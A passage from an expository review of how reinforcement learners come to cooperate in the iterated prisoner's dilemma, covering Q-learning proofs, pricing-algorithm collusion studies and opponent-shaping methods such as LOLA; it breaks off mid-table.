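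Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, whose starting values the programmer can't set directly. Bertrand and colleagues therefore first trained the network against an opponent that moved at random. Defecting is best against such an opponent and earns (3.8 + 2)/2 = 2.9 points a round, more than the 2 points each player gets when both defect. With the payoffs and discount factor above, the values in a table trained this way would be 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. The starting value of cooperating after DD is then above the proof's upper limit of 6.5. If we follow the updates without exploration, the players still reach win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds, so the proof's conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

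The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In the five runs that Bertrand and colleagues show, it moved from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. It first began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and did not return to defecting after CD until around iteration 6,000. Unlike the table in the proof without exploration, the network had to learn to punish. These runs also used one network for both players, so they do not show what two separate networks would do.

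### What changes with separate tables

Two players with separate Q-tables behave exactly like two players sharing one if their tables start out identical and neither explores, because they receive the same payoffs and make the same updates. The two cases differ once the separate tables diverge.

A failed attempt at cooperation can make both players less likely to cooperate. Suppose player 2's initial value for cooperating after DD is 5.5 instead of 6, with everything else as before. After seventeen rounds, player 1 tries cooperation while player 2 still defects, so player 1 gets 1.8 points instead of 3.6. If both players' highest value after a one-sided defection is 6, player 1's value for cooperating falls from 6 to 5.94, and it goes back to defecting. Player 2 gets 3.8 points, which raises its value for defecting after DD from 6.00 to 6.14.

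With a shared table, any change of strategy applies to both players at once, so when one learns to cooperate after DD, the other does too. One player can exploit the other only through a random exploratory move. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis. They cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that learners with separate tables also cooperate most of the time, although they keep switching strategies.

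### Learners that never stop exploring

Many studies of pricing algorithms let exploration fade out, so the learners settle on one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that a program in a real market would have to keep exploring, because conditions change. They therefore have two learners, each with its own table, explore at a constant rate, and measure cooperation by the share of time the learners spend on cooperative strategies.

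Meylahn and Schäfer proved that if the learning rate is small enough, the players return infinitely often to every pair of strategies in which each is a best response to some strategy. This happens because exploration can produce any finite sequence of moves. By chance, one player may act for a long time as if it followed a different strategy, and its opponent then learns the best response to that strategy. The players therefore cannot stay at any equilibrium forever. However, for the discount factors in the simulations, the proof requires learning rates below 0.0004. The main simulations use rates of at least 0.1, and the others go no lower than 0.01. The simulations support the conjecture that the share of time the players spend at each pair settles at a value that does not depend on where they start.

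How long learners stay at an equilibrium depends on how much their Q-values fluctuate and how large a fluctuation it takes to change a strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer consider only the second factor. They measure an equilibrium's stability by the smallest gap between the two Q-values in any row of the Q-table, because a strategy changes when these values swap order, which is most likely where they are closest. They predict that cooperation will dominate if this gap is larger for win-stay, lose-shift than for always-defect.

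For win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is in the rows for CC and DD, where a player could gain by defecting against a cooperator. For always-defect, the gap is the same in every row. Setting the two gaps equal gives the critical discount factor:

γ\* = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The term in square brackets is 1.4 − 0.17 = 1.23, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 1.107. The critical discount factor is therefore 0.6/1.107, or about 0.54.

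Win-stay, lose-shift is already an equilibrium at γ = 0.36 with these payoffs. Between there and 0.54, two learners could in principle keep cooperating, but Meylahn and Schäfer's criterion predicts that they will mostly defect. The smallest gaps at different discount factors are:

| γ | Always-defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.105 | 0.054 | 0.081 |
| 0.55 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.070 |
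| 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.053 |
| 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.220 | 0.025 |
| 0.85 | 0.105 | 0.275 | not an equilibrium |

The critical discount factor compares only the first two strategies, but applying the same measure to Grim suggests why learners hardly ever play it. A Grim player that explores sometimes cooperates by accident after mutual defection (DD). If its opponent cooperates in the same round, the two resume mutual cooperation (CC). As players become more patient, this chance makes cooperating after DD almost as good as defecting, and eventually better. Barfuss and Meylahn likewise found that Grim stops being an equilibrium when players are very patient and explore a moderate amount.

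The formula is simpler in the donation game, where a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b. If exploration is very rare, the critical discount factor is 2c/(b − c), twice the value at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium. Even very patient learners then need b to be more than three times c. Imhof and colleagues found the same ratio for evolving populations in which win-stay, lose-shift had to displace defectors without help from Tit-for-Tat.

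The criterion also helps explain one of Bertrand and colleagues' results. They found no cooperation when each player made its lower-rated move one time in five, and attributed this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being stable. By their formula, win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium at that rate, but its smallest gap is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for always-defect. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a critical discount factor of 0.76, above the 0.6 used in the experiment, so it correctly predicts defection.

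The learning rate does not appear in the formula, but it matters for learners without memory. According to Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024), as these learners stop experimenting, a relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. Players without memory cannot punish a defection, so their cooperation is not an equilibrium of the kind discussed here. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) similarly allows that learners can get stuck in states that are not equilibria.

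### How well the smallest gap predicts cooperation

Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate. They ran each combination ten times, for 200 million rounds per run. One run started with every Q-value at the highest possible payoff and another with every Q-value at the lowest. Three started at the values for the three equilibria, and five started at random.

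The different starts were used to test whether the starting values still mattered at the end. With learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1, the runs mostly reached the same time shares. At much lower rates, the shares could still differ after 200 million rounds. Starting values of the kind that Bertrand and colleagues rely on can therefore matter for a very long time when learning is slow and exploration is rare.

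To keep the results manageable, Meylahn and Schäfer tracked five pairs in which both players use the same strategy: always-defect, Grim, win-stay-lose-shift, always-cooperate and lose-shift. On average, the learners spent between 77% and 90% of the time in one of these pairs, depending on the learning and exploration rates. The Grim pair almost never appeared, and the always-cooperate and lose-shift pairs appeared mainly when R was close to T, so that defecting against a cooperator gained little.

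A combination counted as cooperative if the players spent more than half of the tracked time on win-stay, lose-shift, always-cooperate or lose-shift. The formula predicted this well, with macro F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.92. For each outcome, cooperative or uncooperative, F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that were predicted, and macro F1 averages the two results. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting defection every time scores at most 0.5. Moving the boundary in either direction made the predictions worse. They were also less accurate at high discount factors and outside the main range of learning and exploration rates, with a score of 0.82 when both rates were 0.025.

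Meylahn and Schäfer also counted the moves themselves, because results based on strategies leave out the time players spent on untracked strategy pairs. The formula was very good at predicting whether mutual defection would take up less than half of all rounds, with a score of about 0.95. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 when predicting whether mutual cooperation would take up at least half.

Exploration explains part of the difference. If two players follow win-stay, lose-shift except when they explore, they both cooperate in about 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1, but in only 67% at ε = 0.2. When Meylahn and Schäfer instead required half of the mutual cooperation that such a pair would achieve, the scores rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. They conclude that the formula mainly identifies where defection stops dominating, and predicts full cooperation less reliably.

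The rest of the difference comes largely from rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects. These were most common near the predicted boundary and on its cooperative side. Over a whole run, the two players exploited each other about equally often. Meylahn and Schäfer see a case for counting these rounds as cooperative, because players who take turns exploiting each other earn more on average than players who both defect. But an even split over 200 million rounds could also result from long periods in which one player exploits the other, followed by equally long periods with the roles reversed.

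## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Most research on whether learning algorithms cooperate in practice is about sellers that set prices. Two competing sellers earn more if both charge a high price than if both charge a low one, but each could earn still more by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, buyers pay higher prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating may therefore not break any law.

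Economists call this tacit collusion only if the sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Prices can also stay high because the sellers haven't learned that undercutting would be profitable. Researchers disagree about which of these happens in simulations.

### How a pricing game differs from the prisoner's dilemma

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, uses a market that is simple enough to work through by hand. Two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and production costs nothing. Sixty buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller if it costs no more than 4, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. The competitive price is 1. A seller's profit per round at three of the prices is:

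| Own price | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

If the sellers can charge only 4 or 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 180, R = 120, P = 90 and S = 0. Win-stay, lose-shift could not survive learning in that game, because undercutting gains 60 and one round of punishment at 3 loses only 30. But the sellers can also punish at a price of 1, which loses the cheater 90. Win-stay, lose-shift then becomes an equilibrium for γ above 60/90, or 2/3, and Werner sets γ to 0.95. Players in a prisoner's dilemma must use the same move to cheat and to punish, but sellers with more prices can punish with a lower price than the one used to cheat, so a short punishment can be enough to deter cheating.

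Demand and costs are also less predictable in real markets, and a seller may not know whether a rival has cut its price to win customers or because its costs have fallen.

### Two learners with fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues studied two Q-learners in a market where the products differ somewhat, so the cheaper seller doesn't win every buyer. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.9. Each learner chose from fifteen prices covering slightly more than this range. It remembered both sellers' prices from the last round, so it had 225 states instead of four, and 3,375 entries in its Q-table.

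The learners started by choosing at random and explored less and less over time. A run ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took several hundred thousand rounds or more. Calvano and colleagues then measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers had achieved:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

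The average gain was 85% in the main experiment of 1,000 runs, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random changes in demand reduced it to 80%, or 70% if the changes were larger. The gain fell most when a competitor entered and left the market at random, but it was still above 50%.

If punishments sustain the high prices, sellers that care little about the future should compete. At γ = 0.35 the gain was indeed only 16%, and a gain of up to 12% can arise just because the fifteen available prices don't include the exact competitive price. Learners without memory, which cannot punish, also gained little.

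### Forcing one seller to cut its price

To see how the learners responded to undercutting, Calvano and colleagues waited until both had settled on their strategies. They then forced one learner to cut its price for a single round, after which both followed their learned strategies again. For pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, the average response was:

| Round | Seller forced to cut | Other seller |
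|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | Forced lower price | 1.78 |
| 2 | Slightly above the other seller's price | About 1.54 |
| Next few rounds | Gradual rise | Gradual rise |
| After 5–7 rounds, in most cases | Back to the usual price | Back to the usual price |

The other seller lowered its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. This punishment made the cut unprofitable in over 95% of cases in the main test. On average, a cut reduced the cheater's total discounted profit by 3–4%.

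The cheater's price in round 2 distinguishes this pattern from Tit-for-Tat. In round 1 the other seller was still charging 1.78, so a Tit-for-Tat seller would return to 1.78 in round 2 while its rival copied the cut. The two would then take turns undercutting each other. Instead, both learners charged low prices in round 2, just as two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect after a mistake. If the forced cut was small, the cheater lowered its price further.

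Two Grim players would also both punish, but they would never return to high prices. Calvano and colleagues never observed Grim. In 92% of runs, the learners would return to their usual prices from any of the 225 states. This took them several rounds, whereas win-stay, lose-shift players return after only one round of punishment.

In about half of the pairs, each learner's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they normally charged. At those prices, the average learner gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not playing optimally. Very few pairs chose the best price in all 225 states, so most would fail the test for a learning equilibrium, although the average loss over all states was below 2%.

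### The strategies behind the prices

With 225 states, a learned strategy is hard to classify. Werner's smaller market makes this easier. Pairs of Q-learners there charged an average of 3.97, close to the monopoly price of 4, while pairs of people averaged 2.84 even after some practice. With three sellers, learners and experienced people charged about the same. For two sellers, the learned strategies were:

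| Strategy | All learning settings | 100 best learners |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift, including variants | 34% | 100% |
| Other punishments lasting one round | 19% | 0% |
| Longer punishments | 31% | 0% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0% | 0% |
| Grim | 0% | 0% |

The rest mostly cycled between prices or charged high prices without punishing cuts. Werner ranked the learners by their average profitability across all states, with a penalty for how often they failed to choose the best price. This ranking favours strategies that recover from price cuts, which partly explains why the best hundred all used win-stay, lose-shift. But Tit-for-Tat was also practically absent from the unselected learners.

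In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) reduced the game to two prices, making it a prisoner's dilemma, and used Calvano and colleagues' main learning settings. They set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R. When γ was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, between 5% and 15% of learners ended up with Tit-for-Tat, depending on how much they explored. This is consistent with the proof that Tit-for-Tat is unstable, because these learners gradually stopped exploring and could settle on a strategy that further learning would have changed. Win-stay, lose-shift became more common with more exploration, and was the most common strategy among learners that explored a lot.

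At R = 32 and γ = 0.95, 92% of the learners with the most exploration always defected. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium here by Usui and Ueda's condition, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one. A defector gains 50 − 32 = 18 and loses only 32 − 25 = 7 in a round of punishment, so the learners were right to defect.

Grim was almost absent when the same two learners were paired throughout training. It became the main cooperative strategy when learners kept changing partners within a larger group, so its absence from most pricing simulations may be due to their use of fixed pairs.

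*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes high prices in simulations to algorithms "explicitly learning tit-for-tat" or to statistical mistakes. These results suggest that algorithms that learn to keep prices high usually learn a strategy other than Tit-for-Tat. A firm can still program Tit-for-Tat directly. In an experiment with three sellers, Normann and Sternberg (2021) had a version of it set prices for one seller while people controlled the other two. Prices rose, but the firm using the algorithm earned less than its rivals, much as Tit-for-Tat never outscored an opponent in Axelrod's matches.

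### Could the punishments be an artefact?

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, both learners explore less and less on the same schedule. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin simulate algorithms that operate batteries and argue that imperfect exploration could cause seemingly collusive behaviour. Lambin explains how in *Less than meets the eye* (2024). Each learner forms its first estimates while the other is also experimenting. These estimates may be badly wrong once both stop, but by then neither tries the alternatives often enough to correct them.

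This might happen in Werner's market even with learners that have no memory and maximize only the current round's profit. Against a rival that chooses among the six prices at random, a price of 3 earns 75 on average, 2 earns 70 and 1 earns 45, so both learners come to rate 3 highest. Once both charge 3, they earn 90 each, and their estimates for it rise. Undercutting at 2 would now earn 120, but each learner's estimate for it is still 70. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising that estimate above 90 would take five tries. If the learners stop exploring before then, both keep charging three times the competitive price, although neither can punish the other.

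Lambin argues that the apparent punishments come from the same process and do not cause the high prices. One possible reason is that a forced price cut puts the learners in a state they have rarely visited since they stopped exploring, so their prices there may still depend on old estimates.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that algorithms also start price wars after a rival raises its price, which is strange behaviour for a seller trying to deter undercutting. However, win-stay, lose-shift responds to any difference between the players' moves, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such price wars can be part of an equilibrium. We therefore can't tell from this finding whether the punishments are accidental.

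Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) gives a clearer example of high prices without effective deterrence. Some of his algorithms learned to punish their own price cuts without reacting to the rival's prices, so a rival could undercut them without being punished. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov likewise report in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit seemingly collusive ones.

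In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and examine how this depends on the way the algorithms explore. They had earlier argued that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Lambin reports that algorithms without memory also reach high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, whereas the original experiments had found only modest profit gains for such algorithms.

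The punishments in the main experiment were usually effective, since even a rival that knew a learner's strategy could have gained very little by undercutting it. An accidental punishment deters price cuts as well as a deliberate one, but its existence does not prove that it caused prices to rise.

When exploration fades, some learners end up with strategies that would not otherwise last. In Kasberger and colleagues' simulations with R = 48 and patient players, the most common strategy was lose-shift, which is never an equilibrium. When the learners kept exploring at least 5% of the time, lose-shift became less common and win-stay, lose-shift became more common. Fading exploration therefore cannot fully explain learned cooperation. To address the objection that cooperation depends on fading exploration, Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant in their study of the prisoner's dilemma,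 and cooperation could still dominate.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Stations that choose to adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to help estimate the software's effect on margins.

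Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted an algorithm. When every station in a market of two or three adopted one, margins rose 30%, according to MSI's (2024) summary of a talk by Daniel Ershov, one of the researchers. This pattern suggests that interaction between the algorithms matters, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Writing about the same study, Clark and Ershov (2023) conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

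Researchers cannot tell from the data which strategy the stations used. The software is proprietary, and two sellers that both keep prices high look the same whether they use Tit-for-Tat, Grim or win-stay, lose-shift. The strategies differ in how they respond to a price cut, but researchers cannot force a station to make one, and the cuts that occur may have other causes. The software also may not resemble the simulated learners. Werner describes petrol-pricing algorithms that use neural networks trained on existing data rather than through their own interaction with a market.

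### Faster learners and the choice of algorithm

A million rounds of Q-learning would take 114 years if prices changed every hour, but margins in Germany rose over about two years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests a faster method called soft actor-critic. One neural network estimates how profitable different prices are, and another chooses the price. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates only one table entry at a time.

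Frick's algorithms could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of tests, they punished a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable, compared with 95% in Calvano and colleagues' main test. In Frick's other tests, such a cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. Faster learning therefore narrows the gap with the petrol stations, but the resulting collusion is less reliable.

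Firms could also train algorithms in simulations before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

A firm also chooses how its algorithm learns. Calvano and colleagues suggested studying this choice as a game between the firms, since one firm's exploration makes it harder for the other to learn. Meylahn and Schäfer cite a 2025 analysis of such a game by Carissimo and colleagues, in which players of the prisoner's dilemma choose their learning settings. Simulations that assign both firms the same settings leave out this choice, so they may not predict which algorithms firms would use.

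Some newer studies use language models instead of Q-learners. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) considers markets in which sellers use different models, while most earlier studies covered only two sellers. Unlike a Q-learner that starts with an empty Q-table, a language model may already have been trained on discussions of price wars and Tit-for-Tat. If its weights stay fixed while it sets prices, it can still respond to past prices in its prompt, but it does not undergo the gradual learning that rules out Tit-for-Tat for Q-learners.

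## Learning rules that lead to Tit-for-Tat or close to it

Two learners abandon Tit-for-Tat if each keeps looking for the best response to the other's current strategy. Learners can arrive at Tit-for-Tat, or close to it, if they face a large population instead of a single opponent, or if they account for how the opponent will learn. A designer can also fix a rule of reciprocity in advance and let the agents learn the rest.

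### Reciprocity and forgiveness

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies learners in the donation game, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. The learners use reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's last move and are described by two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the probability of cooperating after it defected.

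| Strategy | Reciprocity p | Forgiveness q |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 |

Of the three strategies that survive mutual learning between two players, only always-defect is reactive, so these learners cannot adopt Grim or win-stay, lose-shift.

Suppose player 1 cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with probability p₂ after cooperation, so in the long run it cooperates in a fraction q₂ + (p₂ − q₂)x of rounds. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

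b[q₂ + (p₂ − q₂)x] − cx

If player 1 cooperates slightly more often, it loses c and gets back b(p₂ − q₂) for each extra act of cooperation. Player 1 therefore benefits from cooperating more often if and only if p₂ − q₂ > c/b, a condition that does not depend on its own strategy.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. Against an opponent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, an extra act of cooperation costs 1 and returns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the opponent's forgiveness q rises to 0.5, the return falls to 0.8, so player 1 should cooperate less.

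Wolfe and Plotkin do not discount future payoffs. With discounting, the condition becomes γ(p₂ − q₂) > c/b, because the return arrives one round after the cost. For Tit-for-Tat, p − q is 1, so the condition reduces to γ > c/b. When γ = c/b, a learner facing Tit-for-Tat is indifferent between its moves, which is the one exception in Usui and Ueda's proof.

### Equal and unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that started with random values of p and q, with c equal to half of b. In each step, every learner played all the others and then changed its p and q in the direction that raised its average payoff fastest, a method called gradient ascent. The learning rate set how far it moved. All probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small error rate.

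When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended at always-defect. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, the population approached Generous Tit-for-Tat, and payoffs came close to those of full cooperation.

Both populations began by becoming less cooperative. With random strategies, p − q is zero on average, well below the threshold of 1/2, so every learner gained by lowering both probabilities. Fast learners soon defected almost all the time. This changed what the slow ones learned, because a learner in a population of defectors rarely gets to respond to cooperation. Its reciprocity therefore barely affects its payoff, while its forgiveness still loses it points in nearly every round. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that forgiveness then falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity.

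A slow learner that started with high reciprocity therefore kept most of it while losing its forgiveness, and ended up near Tit-for-Tat. When all learners had equal learning rates, their reciprocity fell together, too early for any of them to end up there.

Once nobody forgives, the outcome depends on how many reciprocators remain. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a sufficient condition for reciprocity to spread, assuming forgiveness stays at its minimum. If some players use Tit-for-Tat and the rest always defect, the condition requires slightly more than a third to use Tit-for-Tat. Even the defectors then gain by becoming more reciprocal. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the simulated population started moving towards Tit-for-Tat before meeting it. Highly reciprocal players respond to each other's cooperation for many rounds, so those encounters have a larger effect on what they learn.

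Wolfe and Plotkin tested when the learning rates mattered by changing them after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at unequal rates still reached Generous Tit-for-Tat when all its members switched to the same low rate. The population that had started with equal rates still ended at always-defect after switching to unequal ones. Slow learners therefore helped by preserving reciprocity early on, and unequal rates were unnecessary after that.

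### Why learning continues past Tit-for-Tat

Against Tit-for-Tat, p − q is 1, twice the threshold in these simulations, so every learner in a population near Tit-for-Tat gains by cooperating more. Their reciprocity is already at its maximum, so they raise their forgiveness. Some did so before the last defectors had begun to reciprocate, so the population never consisted entirely of Tit-for-Tat players. By step 5,800, all the learners had maximum reciprocity, and their average forgiveness was 0.41.

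The incentive to forgive shrinks as the others become more forgiving, and it disappears when q reaches 1 − c/b, which is 1/2 here. The return from an extra act of cooperation then equals its cost, so a player facing this version of Generous Tit-for-Tat earns the same whatever it does. If forgiveness rises further, defecting earns more than cooperating, and some learners start to exploit the others. In the simulation, a few learners did this when average forgiveness approached 1/2. The rest responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the exploiters soon returned to full reciprocity.

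In the two-player proof, patient learners have the same reason to forgive, but they switch straight to always-cooperate, which the other player can exploit. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners take small steps and can stop at partial forgiveness.

Generous Tit-for-Tat is not a learning equilibrium by Usui and Ueda's definition either, because cooperating and defecting are equally good replies to it. Choosing the right q makes them equal, whereas under Tit-for-Tat they are equal only if the payoffs and the discount factor happen to match. A suitable q exists in the donation game because defecting always saves c. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and no reactive strategy can offset both gains exactly. Where gradient learners would stop in Axelrod's game is an open question.

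The tie also makes Generous Tit-for-Tat fragile. If a population with equal learning rates becomes slightly too forgiving, it never returns to Generous Tit-for-Tat, and in simulations it ends up always defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations at random 500 times for each type of learning rate. Populations with unequal rates always regained full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did.

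Even with equal rates, small random errors in the updates led a population to something like Generous Tit-for-Tat. But two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection, and populations of ten had mixed results. Wolfe and Plotkin's findings are therefore good evidence about large groups in which everyone meets everyone, but they give little reason to expect Tit-for-Tat from two competing programs.

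### Anticipating the opponent's next step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that lets two learners reach Tit-for-Tat without a population. A learner using LOLA assumes that its opponent is about to improve its own strategy and tries to influence that improvement.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' strategies, each consisting of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four states. V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, as though θ₂ were fixed. LOLA instead maximises the payoff that player 1 would get after player 2 had taken one naive learning step. This adds a second term to the update:

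change in θ₁ = α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here α is player 1's learning rate, η is the learning rate it assumes for player 2, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to the two players' strategies. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how player 2's strategy affects player 1's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's strategy affects the direction in which player 2 learns.

Wolfe and Plotkin's condition helps explain why the extra term favours retaliation. Player 2 gains by cooperating more often if p₁ − q₁ exceeds c/b. By forgiving less, player 1 widens this difference, which makes player 2's next step more cooperative. Player 1 then receives b more often, a benefit that a naive learner ignores.

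Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, with γ = 0.96. Apart from a constant, this is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. By Usui and Ueda's conditions, the only learning equilibria are Grim and always-defect. After 50 training runs for each method, the results were:

| Both players | Classified as Tit-for-Tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
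| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Two cooperators earn −1 a round and two defectors −2. Judging by their payoffs, then, LOLA players cooperated most of the time and naive learners hardly ever did. The payoffs are a better guide to cooperation than the percentage of play that counted as Tit-for-Tat. With estimated gradients, the naive learners' payoffs were almost identical in every run, which suggests that no pair learned to cooperate, yet a fifth of the play still counted as Tit-for-Tat.

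A LOLA player also did better than a naive opponent, earning −1.28 to the opponent's −1.54. Each player therefore gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever method the other used. A player that went one step further and expected its opponent to use LOLA earned −1.17 against a LOLA player, less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA players each earned in the same experiment.

### Why the proof does not exclude this result

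The proof concerns learners that maximise their own payoff against a fixed opponent. In Foerster and colleagues' game, such a learner should cooperate after CD when facing Tit-for-Tat. The naive part of LOLA's update also pushes the learner towards cooperating there.

But two players who cooperate almost all the time hardly ever reach CD, so their response there has almost no effect on their current payoffs, and the naive push is very weak. The extra term does not shrink in the same way, because player 1's response to CD determines whether player 2 would profit from defecting after CC, even if player 2 never defects. LOLA can therefore maintain a threat that would lower the player's own payoff if carried out. Two ordinary Q-learners that started with these strategies and kept exploring would still move away from Tit-for-Tat.

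Foerster and colleagues' evidence comes from strategies at the end of training, and they did not prove that LOLA converges to Tit-for-Tat. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA can move away from stable points where naive learners would stay.

### Weaknesses of LOLA and later methods

LOLA assumes that its opponent learns naively, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other's learning without adapting itself. Several later methods keep the basic idea but change the update. According to *LOQA* (2024), one combines LOLA with a more stable kind of look-ahead, and another, COLA, is an attempt to make each player's assumption about the other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents another method of this kind.

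LOLA's standard version also needs to know the opponent's exact strategy, which a competitor would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the strategy from observed moves. In their test game, two players collect coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Players that knew their opponent's strategy took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate it.

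*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for this information. Its player treats a long series of matches as a single task, during which the opponent repeatedly updates its strategy. If the player's actions in an early match teach the opponent to cooperate, the player benefits in later matches, so it can learn to shape the opponent by trial and error, without calculating LOLA's extra term.

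A player profits most against a naive learner by extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but keeping the larger share of the gains. Two players who both try this push each other towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues concluded that cooperation emerges if players train with a mixture of naive learners and others like themselves.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation with a simpler arrangement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their learners were small neural networks that could use the full history of a 100-round match. Each played half its matches against another learner and half against a memory-one strategy with random probabilities, without being told which it was facing. With both learning algorithms tested, the learners learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers revealed the opponent's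 identity or removed the random strategies, the learners ended up defecting.

A learner that doesn't know its opponent must work out during the match how the other player responds, and adapt. Another learner can take advantage of this by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained a new learner against a player that had stopped training but could still adapt during a match, and the new learner learned to extort it. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, they became more cooperative. With one of the two algorithms, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

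The resulting strategies are more complicated than Tit-for-Tat but, like Tit-for-Tat, respond to what the other player does. Ueda proved that a longer memory gives a learner no advantage against a fixed opponent with a short memory. But Weis and colleagues' learners meet many different opponents, so a longer memory helps them identify the one they are facing.

### How the methods do against each other

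Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, compared nine learning methods using Axelrod's payoffs. Their own method, DUOS, has one network that learns how to update another, after training against copies of itself, naive learners and players that almost always cooperate or defect. When it plays, it sees only the moves and its own payoffs. M-FOS and SHAPER are earlier methods that learn to shape naive opponents over many matches. The average payoffs per round in some of the pairings were:

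| First method | Second method | First method's payoff | Second method's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA with estimated opponent | Naive learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
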